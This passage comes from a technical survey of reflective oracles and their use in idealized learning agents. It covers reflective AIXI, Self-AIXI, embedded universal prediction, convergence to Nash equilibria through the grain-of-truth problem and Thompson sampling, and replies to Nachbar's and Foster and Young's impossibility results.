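A limit-computable reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine with access to the oracle could determine whether the guesses would ever again move by more than a given amount, and so find the oracle's answer probabilities. The machine could then look up the probability for a query about itself and do the opposite, as D does. Leike and colleagues conclude that no machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

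Some reflective oracles, however, solve the halting problem. If a machine runs forever on every input, a reflective oracle can give it any cutoff on each input. There is a reflective oracle that sets the cutoff on input n to 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and to 0 if it doesn't. A single query at threshold 1/2 then reveals whether that program halts.

The cutoffs could also record which machines with a halting oracle halt, and no computable sequence of guesses converges to the right answer for all of these machines. So not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, as Wyeth and colleagues point out.

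Wyeth and colleagues show that if an ordinary program can compute a probability distribution over infinite sequences to any desired precision, then that distribution is available to machines with any reflective oracle. In 2025, they left open whether the same is true of any other distributions.

A 1972 theorem by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare seems to answer this, at least for individual sequences of 0s and 1s. It concerns trees that a program can draw level by level, with a computable limit on the number of branches at each point. If such a tree has an infinite branch, then for every uncomputable sequence, it has an infinite branch from which no program can compute that sequence. The tree of partial oracles is such a tree, and each of its infinite branches determines a reflective oracle. So for every uncomputable sequence, there should be a reflective oracle that can't be used to compute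 it. The same reasoning probably extends to other distributions.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a related result for one fixed oracle. It constructs a single predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every distribution available with that oracle. The predictor stores the other distributions' probabilities in its forecasts after the sequences 0, 10, 110 and so on. To store a probability p, it gives probability (1 + p)/3 to the next bit being 1, so tripling that forecast and subtracting 1 recovers p.

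Any infinite sequence begins with at most one of these short sequences, so storing the information changes at most one forecast along that sequence. The new predictor therefore gives every finite sequence at least a third of the probability the original predictor gave it. Kusum does not settle whether the original predictor's forecasts already contain enough information.

### Oracles with limited resources

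An oracle that has to be right only about short computations might be fully computable. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* begins with a version that fails. In that version, each query includes a number n, and the oracle must be right about any machine that finishes within a time limit polynomial in n, such as n².

A machine can, however, use the oracle to extend its own time limit. It simulates a long program for n steps and, if the program hasn't finished, queries the oracle about what the same machine would return if given 2ⁿ instead of n. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n digits, so the machine still finishes within its limit. The machine given 2ⁿ does the same with a larger limit, and so on. To be right about the first machine, the oracle would have to be right about any program that halts, however long it takes.

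The post therefore sets one limit for the whole chain. Every machine that a computation leads to, directly or through other machines, must keep its running time and query lengths within the original limit. Only finitely many queries are short enough, so an equilibrium exists for them and a program can find it. If a machine exceeds the limit, the oracle may give any answer.

Such an oracle could still be powerful. The post argues that it can handle computations that use limited memory but run for a very long time. Each machine carries out a few steps, then queries the oracle for the output of a machine that continues from the current memory contents, which are written into the query. No machine runs for long, and the final answer passes back along the chain of queries.

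The oracle could also search many possibilities with one query. Suppose a puzzle's solution is a string of m bits that is easy to check. A machine picks a string of m bits uniformly at random and returns 1 if it solves the puzzle. If there is a solution, the machine returns 1 with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ; otherwise, it never does. A query with a threshold strictly between 0 and 2⁻ᵐ therefore reveals whether a solution exists. The probability never equals the threshold, so there is no tie.

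The post calls these results "super-preliminary" and says they took about two hours to work out. It suggests using the oracle to build a time-limited version of AIXI, an idealized learning agent, but doesn't attempt this. Commenters say the proof of the memory result is unclear and the argument for the oracle's existence isn't rigorous, though one expects the argument to hold. Commenters also ask for an upper bound on what such an oracle can compute, which the post doesn't give.

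## How can a learning agent include itself in the world it predicts?

The oracle agents described so far start with a program for their world, or with a mixture of candidate programs. A learning agent has to find out from experience which program describes its world. In the standard idealized models of such learning, the candidate worlds don't include the learner, and researchers soon used reflective oracles to address this problem.

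### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it, including programs that flip coins. Each program has a prior weight, which halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. The prediction is a weighted average of what the programs predict, and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights after each symbol. The average gives every sequence at least w times the probability that a program with prior weight w gives it. A predictor with this property for every hypothesis in a class is called a universal mixture. It learns quickly, because if the true program has prior weight w, the mixture's total expected loss exceeds that program's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of 1/1000, that is about 10 bits over the whole infinite sequence.

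AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this method to an agent that acts. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and return percepts. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at.

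Solomonoff induction's mixture of hypotheses is itself one of the hypotheses, because an ordinary program can approximate from below the probability it gives to any sequence, and a hypothesis requires only that. But a forecast of the next symbol is a ratio of two such probabilities, and no program can compute these ratios to a chosen precision. The hypotheses therefore leave out worlds in which something reads the forecasts and reacts to them.

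Suppose each bit of a sequence is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 in a tie. The predictor then gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. If some program of weight w generated this sequence, the predictor would give the first n bits a probability of at least w for every n, which is impossible because 2⁻ⁿ eventually falls below w. So no program generates the sequence, and the predictor never learns it, even though we can state the rule in one sentence.

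Another problem with AIXI is that its hypotheses describe only the environment and treat its actions as coming from outside. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class. The guarantee that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth therefore doesn't apply to an environment that contains a second AIXI agent.

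### Treating actions as part of the sequence

An obvious fix is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, treating actions and percepts as symbols in a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They write that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

One test of joint AIXI uses about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never learns this rule. The probability it gives to the correct reward falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so the product of these probabilities goes to 0. Standard AIXI avoids this problem because one of its hypotheses is exactly this rule, so the product can never fall below that hypothesis's initial weight, whatever the actions are.

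The joint mixture differs in that its hypotheses must also predict the actions, and each action raises or lowers their weights. A hypothesis with the right rule for rewards can therefore lose weight to one that predicts actions better. In this environment, the harmful hypotheses predict that the sequence will end. We can infer this from another of Wyeth and Hutter's results. If we rescale the mixture at every step so that the probabilities of the possible symbols add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Rescaling would not have removed probability from the wrong reward, so the missing probability must have been on the sequence ending. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works for environments with randomness, but they leave the question open.

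These proofs leave open whether joint AIXI would behave badly in practice. The harmful action sequences are uncomputable and specially constructed, and joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, may never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because it is hard to prove anything about joint AIXI's actions, which come from a process outside its hypothesis class.

### Oracle machines as hypotheses

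In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor defined reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI by changing the hypotheses to probabilistic oracle machines that all consult the same reflective oracle. If a machine might never halt, the oracle divides the probability of that among the machine's possible outputs, leaving no probability for the sequence ending. The predictor and the agent are oracle machines too, the same kind of machine as their hypotheses.

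The proof that the predictor is an oracle machine uses rejection sampling. To predict what follows a given history, the machine picks a hypothesis at random according to the prior weights and generates a new sequence from it. If the sequence begins with the history, the machine returns the next symbol. Otherwise, it discards the sequence and starts again. The symbols it returns have exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

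The agent has to plan over an unlimited future, which it can do to any precision if later rewards count for less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and successive rewards have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Rewards after the twentieth can then change the total by at most about a millionth. The agent can estimate the value of each action by looking far enough ahead, using the oracle to get the mixture's probabilities.

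Estimates alone are not enough to choose an action, because no amount of precision can confirm that two values are equal. Wyeth and colleagues use the same kind of comparison machine as the 2015 agent, but replace each action's expected utility with its value over the whole future. Although the machine can only estimate these values, it can still return 1 with exactly the right probability. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while improving its estimate of the target probability. It stops when the number is clearly above or below the target, which happens with probability 1. The agent then chooses with a single query, as before.

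Reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than AIXI, even though its hypothesis class is larger. With a suitable oracle, it is limit-computable. Exact AIXI is not limit-computable, according to Meulemans and colleagues, but a version that only has to come within a chosen margin of the best action is. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in choosing between actions of nearly or exactly equal value, where reflective AIXI is allowed to randomize.

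Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But they consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat the possibility of improving itself. They also mention a more radical 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, which treats the agent as only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. This model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence.

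### A mixture that contains itself

Rejection sampling requires prior weights that a machine can compute to any precision and that add up to 1. The usual simplicity-based weights meet neither condition. A program can only approximate them from below, as it discovers shorter descriptions, and they add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues found a construction that also works for these weights.

Let m(x) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the completed hypotheses give to a history x. The natural forecast for the probability that symbol a comes next is m(xa)/m(x). A machine can sample from a forecast even if it can only compute lower bounds that converge to the probabilities. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the symbols, enlarges each symbol's share as its lower bound rises, and outputs the symbol whose share contains a randomly chosen point. But a share can never shrink,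 because the machine may already have produced output based on it.

The estimated ratio m(xa)/m(x) can fall even as the estimates of m(xa) and m(x) rise. If they rise from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.12 and 0.4, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but the machine can't take back the probability it has already assigned. The oracle can't solve this by completing m either, because it completes machines, and no known machine samples from m.

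The solution is a machine, Q, that divides by a different number. Q uses a quine to obtain its own source code, then asks the oracle about its own completed forecasts. Let C(x) be the probability that Q's completion gives to the history x. After x, Q outputs a with probability

m(xa)/C(x).

The oracle lets Q find C(x) to any precision, so the estimate of this ratio can rise steadily along with the estimate of m(xa).

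Q can divide by its own prediction without circularity. It finds C(x) by binary search, which never runs Q, and C(x) is well defined because a reflective oracle already has a completion for every machine, including Q.

The probabilities must also add up to no more than 1. Over all possible next symbols, m(xa) adds up to m(x), so this requires C(x) to be at least m(x). Before any symbols appear, C is 1 and m is at most 1. Now suppose C(x) ≥ m(x) for some history x. The completion gives a at least the probability that Q does, so

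C(xa) ≥ C(x) · m(xa)/C(x) = m(xa).

The condition therefore still holds after one more symbol, and by induction it holds for every history. C(x) is also never 0, because some hypothesis in the class gives every finite history a positive probability.

For example, suppose the weights add up to 0.8, with m(0) = 0.48 and m(1) = 0.32. At the first step, Q outputs 0 with probability 0.48 and 1 with probability 0.32, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Suppose the oracle distributes the missing 0.2 between the two symbols, raising their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. If the first symbol is 0, and m(00) = 0.3 and m(01) = 0.18, Q divides both weights by 0.6. It then outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle again distributes the missing 0.2.

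The inequality also shows that C is a universal mixture. For each hypothesis, m(x) is at least that hypothesis's weight times its probability for x, and C(x) is at least m(x). Since Q is an oracle machine, its completion is one of the hypotheses. C's forecasts may not be in the same proportions as m's, but learning only requires that C never fall below m.

The contrary sequence that defeats Solomonoff induction now has a counterpart inside the hypothesis class, a machine D that queries the oracle on whether Q's next bit will be 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Because D is in the class, Q's completed forecasts must converge to D's true probabilities. But if a forecast is above 1/2, D is certain to output 0, and if it is below 1/2, D is certain to output 1. Either way, the forecast is off by more than 1/2, so with probability 1 this happens only finitely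 many times. From some point on, the forecast is exactly 1/2, and D's outputs become more and more like fair coin tosses. The forecast can equal 1/2 exactly because, as Wyeth and colleagues note, the oracle influences the mixture when it completes machines that may not halt.

### Predicting your own later actions

Both standard and reflective AIXI assume, when planning, that they will choose the best action at every future step. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action after any history) and learns about it from its past actions. Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments and another over policies. For each available action, it calculates the expected total reward if it takes that action and then behaves as the policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

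Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.6 now or open a door and then choose between rewards of 1 and 0. If we ignore discounting, AIXI values the door at 1, because its plan includes choosing the 1. Self-AIXI values the door at the probability it assigns to choosing the 1. If its policy mixture puts this probability at 0.5, it takes the 0.6. But if it has seen itself take the larger reward in similar choices, the probability rises above 0.6 and it starts opening the door.

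In this way, looking one step ahead can eventually amount to full planning. Meulemans and colleagues describe the process for agents that plan k steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. Once an agent has learned to predict its own k-step planning, its new plans effectively cover 2k steps, and so on. They add that the value of continuing as predicted is usually much easier to approximate than the value of the best possible plan.

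Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's. These require the policy class to contain Self-AIXI's own policy, but they didn't construct such a class. Adding the policy to an existing class may not work, because this changes the policy mixture, which changes the predicted rewards and may change the policy. The class must already contain the policy the agent adopts when it uses that class.

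The class of all policies that oracle machines can carry out meets this requirement, and Q's construction supplies a policy mixture inside it. Wyeth and colleagues show that an oracle machine can then estimate the actions' values and use oracle queries to choose between them, so Self-AIXI's policy also belongs to the class. Their first theorem applies to any environment mixture whose forecasts an ordinary program can compute to any precision. No program can list all such environments, so a second theorem uses oracle machines for the environments as well. Meulemans and colleagues independently reached a similar result.

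Another of Catt and colleagues' conditions concerns histories that the agent's own policy would not produce. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural, don't address it, and say nobody has shown that it holds for any pair of policy and environment classes. Such histories matter in the door example because an agent that has never faced a choice like the one behind the door has no evidence about what it would do there, and could keep taking the 0.6 forever. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) raises the related concern that Self-AIXI must explore enough to gather accurate data about the world.

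Wyeth and colleagues consider it sensible for a single agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment, but they find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share one. The real environment doesn't have to use an oracle, as long as it is among the agent's hypotheses.

### One hypothesis for agent and environment

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It uses its actions to update only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts to update only its beliefs about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues instead use a single mixture over what they call universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates on both, so if it believes another agent may be running the same program, its own actions are evidence about what the other will do.

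Joint AIXI also uses a single mixture, but its behavior lies outside its hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem in two ways. One extends the reflective-oracle approach to universes, and the other replaces the oracle with what they call a reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists. The 2015 oracle answers yes-or-no questions about individual machines, so a universal predictor such as Q has to be built from its answers. The inductor is itself a universal predictor, and its hypotheses include universes whose agents predict with that same inductor.

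A joint mixture can learn faster when agents resemble one another. Suppose a universe has weight 1/1000, and its policy and its environment, considered separately, also have a total weight of 1/1000 each. The joint predictor's total loss is then at most about 10 bits, compared with about 20 for separate mixtures. These are only upper limits, and the actual losses may be equal. In universes where the agents are less alike than the prior suggests, the joint predictor's limit is higher than that of separate mixtures. Averaged over the prior, though, its loss is never greater than theirs.

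These agents use evidential decision theory, which favors the action with the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other player does, so an agent that follows causal decision theory defects even against an exact copy of itself. An evidential agent that knows it faces a copy expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

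The agents may also have to discover that they are copies. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to the other having a policy drawn independently from the same prior. An agent cooperates when it currently assigns a probability above 1/2 to the other being a copy.

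With α = 0.1, both agents defect at first. They always make the same move, as copies would, so each round raises the probability each agent assigns to the other being a copy. Suppose a policy drawn from the prior has a 1/8 chance of defecting three times in a row against a player who also defects, and a 1/16 chance of doing so four times. That probability is then about 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

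This outcome depends on the prior. If α is low enough and the prior gives enough weight to policies that always defect, the agents never get strong enough evidence to stop defecting. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α on grounds of simplicity, because the description of a universe with two copies of an agent is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This alone doesn't ensure cooperation, because the connection between policy and environment may be too weak.

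Two equilibrium concepts apply to agents that include themselves in the world they predict. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Under suitable conditions, agents in repeated games approach such an equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share a rule for predicting what would follow from actions they never take. This rule is a probability distribution over permitted universes. It comes from outside the agents and might reflect, for example, that a designer gave both players the same program.

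Mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma meets both definitions if each player believes that if it defected, the other would too. To define this belief when nobody ever defects, Meulemans and colleagues start with a small probability ε that both defect and a probability 1 − ε that both cooperate, then let ε shrink to 0. For every ε above 0, a player that defects can be certain that the other defects too. Neither player defects in the limit, so no observation confirms or contradicts the belief. Cooperation depends on this untested belief, because defecting is again the best response if the players instead treat each other's choices as independent of their own.

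## Do agents that learn about one another reach equilibrium?

Agents with a reflective oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. In 1993, before reflective oracles were introduced, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied whether players settle into a Nash equilibrium when they repeat the same game forever and learn by Bayes' rule.

In their setting, every player sees what the others did after each round. A strategy is a full policy for the repeated game. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and follows the strategy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Players need not know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

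Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability, called a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use. Even though this probability can be as small as one in a billion, the condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on that player's prior. If we pick a class of strategies and give the players priors over it, their best replies may fall outside the class, and then each player has ruled out what the others are doing. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs over that class.

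### Small classes and large ones

Kalai and Lehrer had a small solution for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using a class of grim-trigger strategies. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy with no fixed round, which cooperates for as long as the opponent does.

Suppose both players' priors include only strategies in this class. Once either has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first. If she is sure that her opponent will first defect in round 10, and she cares enough about later rounds, her best plan is to cooperate through round 8 and defect from round 9, which is a grim-trigger strategy. Any prior over the class likewise has a best reply in the class, so both players have a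 grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or, from some round on, both defect forever.

Adding a single strategy can break this. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced Leike and colleagues' result, uses tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player thinks that her opponent very probably always defects but may be playing tit for tat. Her best reply may be to defect until the opponent cooperates, then switch to a cooperative strategy. This reply is not in the enlarged class, because grim triggers never return to cooperation after a defection and tit for tat cooperates at the start. If we add it too, players can have new beliefs, and the best replies to those beliefs may also be outside the class.

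The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but no prior can give positive probability to every strategy in it. The class is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies, because at most ten can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on.

Because there are only countably many computable strategies, a player's prior can give every one of them positive probability, but her best reply may then be uncomputable. Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies, who wins when the coins match, has such a prior and cares only about the current round. Her best reply is to show whichever face she thinks the second player is more likely to show. If a program could compute this reply, another program could compute the opposite and play it as the second player. She would always give that second program's next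 move a probability of at most 1/2, so, as with the contrary sequence for Solomonoff induction, it could not have positive prior probability. This contradicts her prior, so no program can compute her best reply. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

### Strategies that share an oracle

The solution is to fix one reflective oracle and take all the strategies that oracle machines can carry out with it. This class is countable and includes every computable strategy. It also includes a universal mixture that gives positive probability to every strategy in the class. Each player can use this mixture as its belief about each opponent, and the belief then contains a grain of truth for any opponent from the class.

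The class also contains the best replies, because an oracle machine can plan against any opponents in the class, as reflective AIXI does. The contrary program in Matching Pennies no longer causes a contradiction. The first player's forecast eventually equals 1/2, and her choice then depends on a random oracle answer, so running her program separately doesn't reveal what she will choose.

Players who already know one another's programs have nothing to learn. For this case, Leike and colleagues showed that for any computable game, however long, there are oracle machines that each play a best reply to all the others. Their replies are best even after moves that nobody makes in equilibrium, a property called subgame perfection. This extends the 2015 result on single-round games.

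### When the players know the game

Wyeth and colleagues combine the oracle class with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. They assume that every player knows the rules and her own payoffs and sees the others' actions. Each player also uses the universal mixture as her belief about each opponent and plays a best reply from the class. Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

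In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. Play is within ε of such an equilibrium if the possible futures of the game have nearly the same probabilities as they would under that equilibrium.

The grain of truth makes each player's forecasts converge to the true probabilities of the others' moves. Each player then plays a best reply to nearly correct forecasts, which is almost what an equilibrium requires. But the forecasts become reliable only for histories that occur. A player who defects forever may always be wrong about what would have happened if she had cooperated. The theorem therefore shows that the course of play comes close to that of an equilibrium, but not that the players' full strategies form one.

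In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing each face about half the time, even though a Bayesian player never needs to randomize. When two actions have equal value, always choosing heads is as good as tossing a coin, so every belief has a deterministic best reply. But there may be no oracle machine that can carry out that reply, because a machine can't reliably detect exact ties and so can't follow the rule "show heads whenever the values are equal, and the better face otherwise." It can follow the oracle's answer, which is random at a tie.

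Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player to begin with an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent has usually played rock may sensibly choose paper instead of randomizing. On their account, players reach equilibrium by learning, although the theorem gives no bound on how long that takes.

The 2016 paper had already claimed this result as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, write that it did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. The paper built a mixture over environments but never explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the theorem requires. It also stated that all the players must know that the others are Bayesian, when each player only has to give the others' strategies positive probability.

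### When the players don't know the game

Suppose a player sees only her own actions, observations and rewards. She doesn't know the payoffs, and may not know that anyone else is playing. Her hypotheses are all the environments that oracle machines can generate. One of these is the real game, including her opponents, so she again has a grain of truth.

This is no longer enough for a Bayesian player. Leike and colleagues show why with a game of Matching Pennies in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first player wins two-thirds of the rounds. Neither is playing well, because the first could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

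Two players can play forever without approaching an equilibrium if each begins 99 percent confident that she will get a reward of 0 forever once she departs from her current pattern. The other 1 percent of her prior covers every environment in the class, including the true one. Departing then has an expected value of at most 0.01, while continuing is worth far more if later rewards count for enough. We can also choose the hypothesis that departing is punished to predict everything she sees exactly as well as the rest of her prior does, so its probability never falls. Both players therefore continue their patterns forever, each acting optimally by her own beliefs.

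Knowing the game would rule out this threat. A player who knows she is playing Matching Pennies knows she can win half the rounds on average by tossing a coin, whatever her opponent does, so the second player would not settle for winning only a third of them.

Leike and colleagues avoid the problem with Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933. A player draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, instead of averaging over all of them. She acts for a while as if it were certainly true, then draws again. In the example, the second player eventually draws a hypothesis on which departing is safe and profitable. She departs, nothing terrible happens, and the probability of the threat falls to zero.

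She has to follow each hypothesis long enough to test it, because some rewards appear only after several unusual actions in a row. Later rewards have less weight, and she follows each hypothesis until the total weight of the remaining rewards has fallen to a chosen fraction of its value at the start of the trial. If successive rewards have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, that total falls to an eighth of its starting value in three rounds. The chosen fraction shrinks over time, so the trials get longer.

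Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the player's future reward and the best she could still get tends to 0. The convergence theorem follows from this. Each player's real environment, which includes the other players, belongs to the class, so her expected gap tends to 0. The gap is never negative, so a small expected gap makes a large gap unlikely. For example, if the expected gap is 0.001, the probability of a gap of 0.05 or more is at most 2 percent. So for every ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1. With finitely many players, the probability that all of them are within ε at once also tends to 1, and their strategies then form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

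This result covers far more situations than Kalai and Lehrer's theorem because the game doesn't have to repeat. But its guarantee is weaker in one way, because lapses become less and less likely at any given time but may never stop.

Asymptotic optimality also doesn't account for rewards that earlier exploration has made unattainable. If the threat in the example were real, a Thompson sampler would eventually trigger it and get zero reward from then on. The sampler would still count as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could get more than 0 after that point.

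In Matching Pennies, both players end up winning about half the time. Each could get 1/2 by tossing a coin, so a player within ε of a best reply expects at least 1/2 − ε. The two players' expected rewards add up to 1 if they weight the future the same way, so neither can expect more than 1/2 + ε. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem doesn't ensure cooperation, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The players also don't generally reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because they don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

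Wyeth and colleagues also tighten the conditions on the prior. Simplicity-based weights add up to less than 1, which the 2016 paper called unimportant. The shortfall is harmless for a predictor, because the oracle can fill in the missing probability, but a Thompson sampler has to draw a hypothesis from the weights. If they add up to 0.8, the draw fails a fifth of the time, and the algorithm doesn't specify what the player does then. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the results might not add up to 1. The 2025 theorem therefore requires weights that an oracle machine can compute to any precision and that add up to exactly 1. With a limit-computable oracle and a suitable prior, the resulting strategies are limit-computable too.

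### Nachbar's theorem

The oracle class seems to conflict with earlier proofs that learning of this kind is impossible. John Nachbar's results of 1997 and 2005 concern repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who can't randomize can guarantee herself more by moving second than by moving first. Matching Pennies qualifies, but the Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because defecting is always better. In such games, no class of strategies can meet all four of these conditions.

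| Condition | Requirement | Does the oracle class meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability | Each player learns to predict the others' actions | Yes |
| Caution and symmetry | Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping its actions, give another strategy in the class | Yes |
| Purity | For some ε above 0, every randomized strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the original gives probability above ε | No |
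| Consistency | Each player always has an approximately best reply in the class | Yes |

Matching Pennies shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose the first player's best reply is a deterministic strategy in the class. By symmetry, the class also contains the strategy that shows the opposite face from hers in every round. Against that opponent, she must learn to predict its moves, and her best reply is then to match them. But her strategy never matches them, so it can't be a best reply. Purity extends this argument to randomized strategies by giving each one a deterministic counterpart.

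To show that the oracle class violates purity, Wyeth and colleagues number all the oracle machines and construct a strategy that handles one machine per round. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle on whether machine t would take action 1 with probability above 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is no and the other action if the answer is yes. If machine t is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the strategy gives probability 0 to the action that machine t takes in that round. Therefore, no deterministic machine can be the strategy's counterpart.

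This fully answers Nachbar's theorem for the oracle class, but it doesn't help ordinary programs. With two actions, a program's deterministic counterpart can estimate the program's action probabilities to within 0.1 and always take the action with the higher estimate. That action has a true probability of at least 0.4, so ordinary computable strategies meet the purity condition and must fail one of the theorem's other conditions. The same method doesn't work for oracle machines, because the estimates come from oracle calls. When a call falls exactly on a cutoff, its answer is random, so the counterpart can take different actions on different runs and is no longer deterministic. Avoiding the theorem this way depends on randomness whose probabilities no ordinary program can compute.

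### Small changes to the payoffs

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young analyzed Matching Pennies with a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, added to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only if she expects exactly the same reward from heads and tails. Foster and Young argue that this has probability 0 with the altered payoffs, so the players don't randomize. If they also learned to predict each other, one could exploit the other's predictable choices, and the other would have a reason to change. So with probability 1, the players don't learn to predict each other and don't converge to an equilibrium.

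Wyeth and colleagues reply first that the oracle class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real payoffs. This is correct but not very satisfying on its own, because it excludes almost all of Foster and Young's games without showing what would happen in them. Many small changes to the payoffs are also computable, such as paying the first player 1.001 instead of 1 when both coins show heads.

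Their other reply deals with those changes. With a payoff of 1.001, a first player who cares only about the current round is indifferent when the second shows heads with probability 1/2.001, or about 0.49975. Her forecast has to equal this number exactly. The oracle can make it do so without a coincidence, because it influences her mixture when it completes machines that may never halt. The game is still computable, so the convergence theorem applies and the players approach an equilibrium.

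This answers the objection for computable payoffs, but it gives less reason to expect the same of real players, because it depends on the two faces having exactly equal expected reward. If an approximate oracle's forecast were off by a billionth, one face would be strictly better, and a player who maximized expected reward would show it every time.

### Choosing an equilibrium

As in single-round games, the theorems don't determine which of several equilibria the players reach. Choosing an oracle partly selects the equilibria of all games before anyone plays. A fuller theory would explain how players arrive at an equilibrium, perhaps through something like negotiation, without assuming that they already share an oracle.

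Practical agents would need strategies that run within realistic limits on time and memory, which limit-computability doesn't guarantee. Better results may be possible even with unlimited computation, such as convergence to subgame-perfect equilibria, or exploration that gives up less reward than Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues leave open how special reflective oracles are among possible solutions to the grain of truth problem.

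Agents also face things other than opponents that are too complex to simulate, and it is unclear how much a reflective oracle helps with these. An agent could instead use incomplete hypotheses, which restrict what can happen without giving every event a probability. For example, a hypothesis might be that an opponent never makes the same move twice in a row, with the first move left open. The agent could learn this pattern without a full model of the opponent. Because an incomplete hypothesis doesn't determine expected rewards, the agent would need a different rule for choosing what to do, such as minimizing the most it could lose compared with the best strategy in hindsight.

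## How can a market price statements about its own prices?

No program can compute a reflective oracle, because another program could then look up the oracle's answer probabilities and do the opposite. Statements about a market's own prices create a similar problem for a market in mathematical statements, but an ordinary program can still run one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such a market, which only needs to set its prices near a fixed point each day, not exactly at one.

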